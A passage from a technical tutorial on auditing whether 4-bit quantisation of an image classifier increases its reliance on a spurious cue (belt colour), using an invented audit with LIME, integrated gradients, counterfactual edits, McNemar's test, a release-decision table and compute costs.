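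LIME gives the belt 10 per cent of the attribution in the original network, 11 per cent when the auditor repeats it with another seed, and 22 per cent in the 4-bit version. With integrated gradients, computed on a simulated copy, the belt's share rises from 8 to 17 per cent. Both methods show a similar increase, but the belt patches might still hold information about the cap that earlier layers moved there.

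The auditor edits 400 new photographs, changing the belt's colour, the cap or a section of wall. The table shows the average fall in the log-odds of the original photograph's correct label after these edits.

| Edit | Original | 4-bit version |
|---|---|---|
| Belt colour | 0.40 | 1.10 |
| Cap | 6.00 | 5.80 |
| Wall | 0.05 | 0.07 |

For the belt, the average D is 0.70. The standard deviation is 2.0 and the standard error is 0.10, so the 95 per cent interval runs from about 0.50 to 0.90. The effects of the cap and the wall hardly change, which rules out a general increase in sensitivity. Changing the belt changes the label of 40 photographs in the 4-bit version and 16 in the original. Six photographs change label in both, so b is 34, c is 10 and the p-value is about 0.0002.

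The 4-bit version relies more on the belt. Its accuracy did not fall, because belt colour predicts the label in the test photographs as it did in training. The model could make more mistakes if the factory changed the belts, so the shift matters even though the accuracy test did not detect it.

If the belt edit had instead lowered both models' log-odds by 0.40, with the same standard error, the 90 per cent interval for D would have been about −0.16 to +0.16. With a declared margin of 0.20, the auditor could have concluded that the attention shift did not increase reliance on belt colour.

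### From results to action

A good result on one measure should not compensate for a bad result on another. *Protocol-Aware Auditing of Domain-Blind Feature Attribution in Network Intrusion Detection* (2026) uses this rule because it found, for example, that explanations can agree closely with each other but align poorly with the model. In the table, "accuracy" includes accuracy on rare groups, and "cue effect" means the effect of editing an unintended feature.

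| Accuracy | Attention and maps | Cue effect | Action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equivalent | Within the noise floor | Equivalent | Release |
| Equivalent | Outside the noise floor | Equivalent | Release, with new explanations made from the compressed model |
| Equivalent | Outside the noise floor | Uncertain | Test more pairs before release |
| Equivalent | Either | Larger | Add bits where they reduce the effect, or retrain |
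| Lower | Flatter, same order | Equivalent | Try more bits for queries and keys |
| Lower | Within the noise floor | Equivalent | Check the software, values and feed-forward layers |
| Lower | Either | Larger | Retrain, or use a less compressed version |

If the cue has a large effect in both models, compression did not cause the problem, and the developers need to correct the original.

A larger cue effect may come from layers other than attention. To find the source, the auditor can return one part of the network at a time to 8 bits and repeat the edits. In the invented audit, suppose that restoring the queries and keys reduces the belt effect from 1.10 to 0.50, while restoring the feed-forward layers reduces it only to 1.05. The extra bits then belong in the queries and keys. If no combination within the size limit works, the developers can retrain the network with the rounding in place,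 using photographs in which belt colour no longer predicts the label. The new version needs a fresh set of test pairs, since the developers used the old ones to guide the repair.

### Costs and access

The table shows roughly how much computation each step of the invented audit takes for its 400 photographs, assuming 50 steps for integrated gradients and 1,000 altered copies per photograph for LIME. A run means passing one image through one network.

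| Step | Access needed | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Three edits per photograph | Labels, preferably with scores | 3,200 runs, plus the work of editing |
| Attention comparison | Queries and keys | 800 runs |
| Integrated gradients | Weights, and a simulated copy if activations are rounded | 40,000 runs with gradients |
| LIME | Scores | 800,000 runs |
| Calibration floor | Original weights, quantiser and calibration data | One quantisation per sample |
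| Retraining floor | Training data and code | 19 training runs |

An outside auditor who can only send inputs and receive scores can still carry out the edits and LIME if the developer gives access to both the original and the compressed model. An auditor who receives only labels can still use McNemar's test, but it misses changes too small to alter a label.

When time is short and the designers already suspect a cue, the edits should come first because they test it directly and need few runs. The edits can't reveal a cue that nobody has thought of, so a search for unknown cues should start with attention and gradient maps, which need the least computation. LIME can then check the inputs on which the models differ most.
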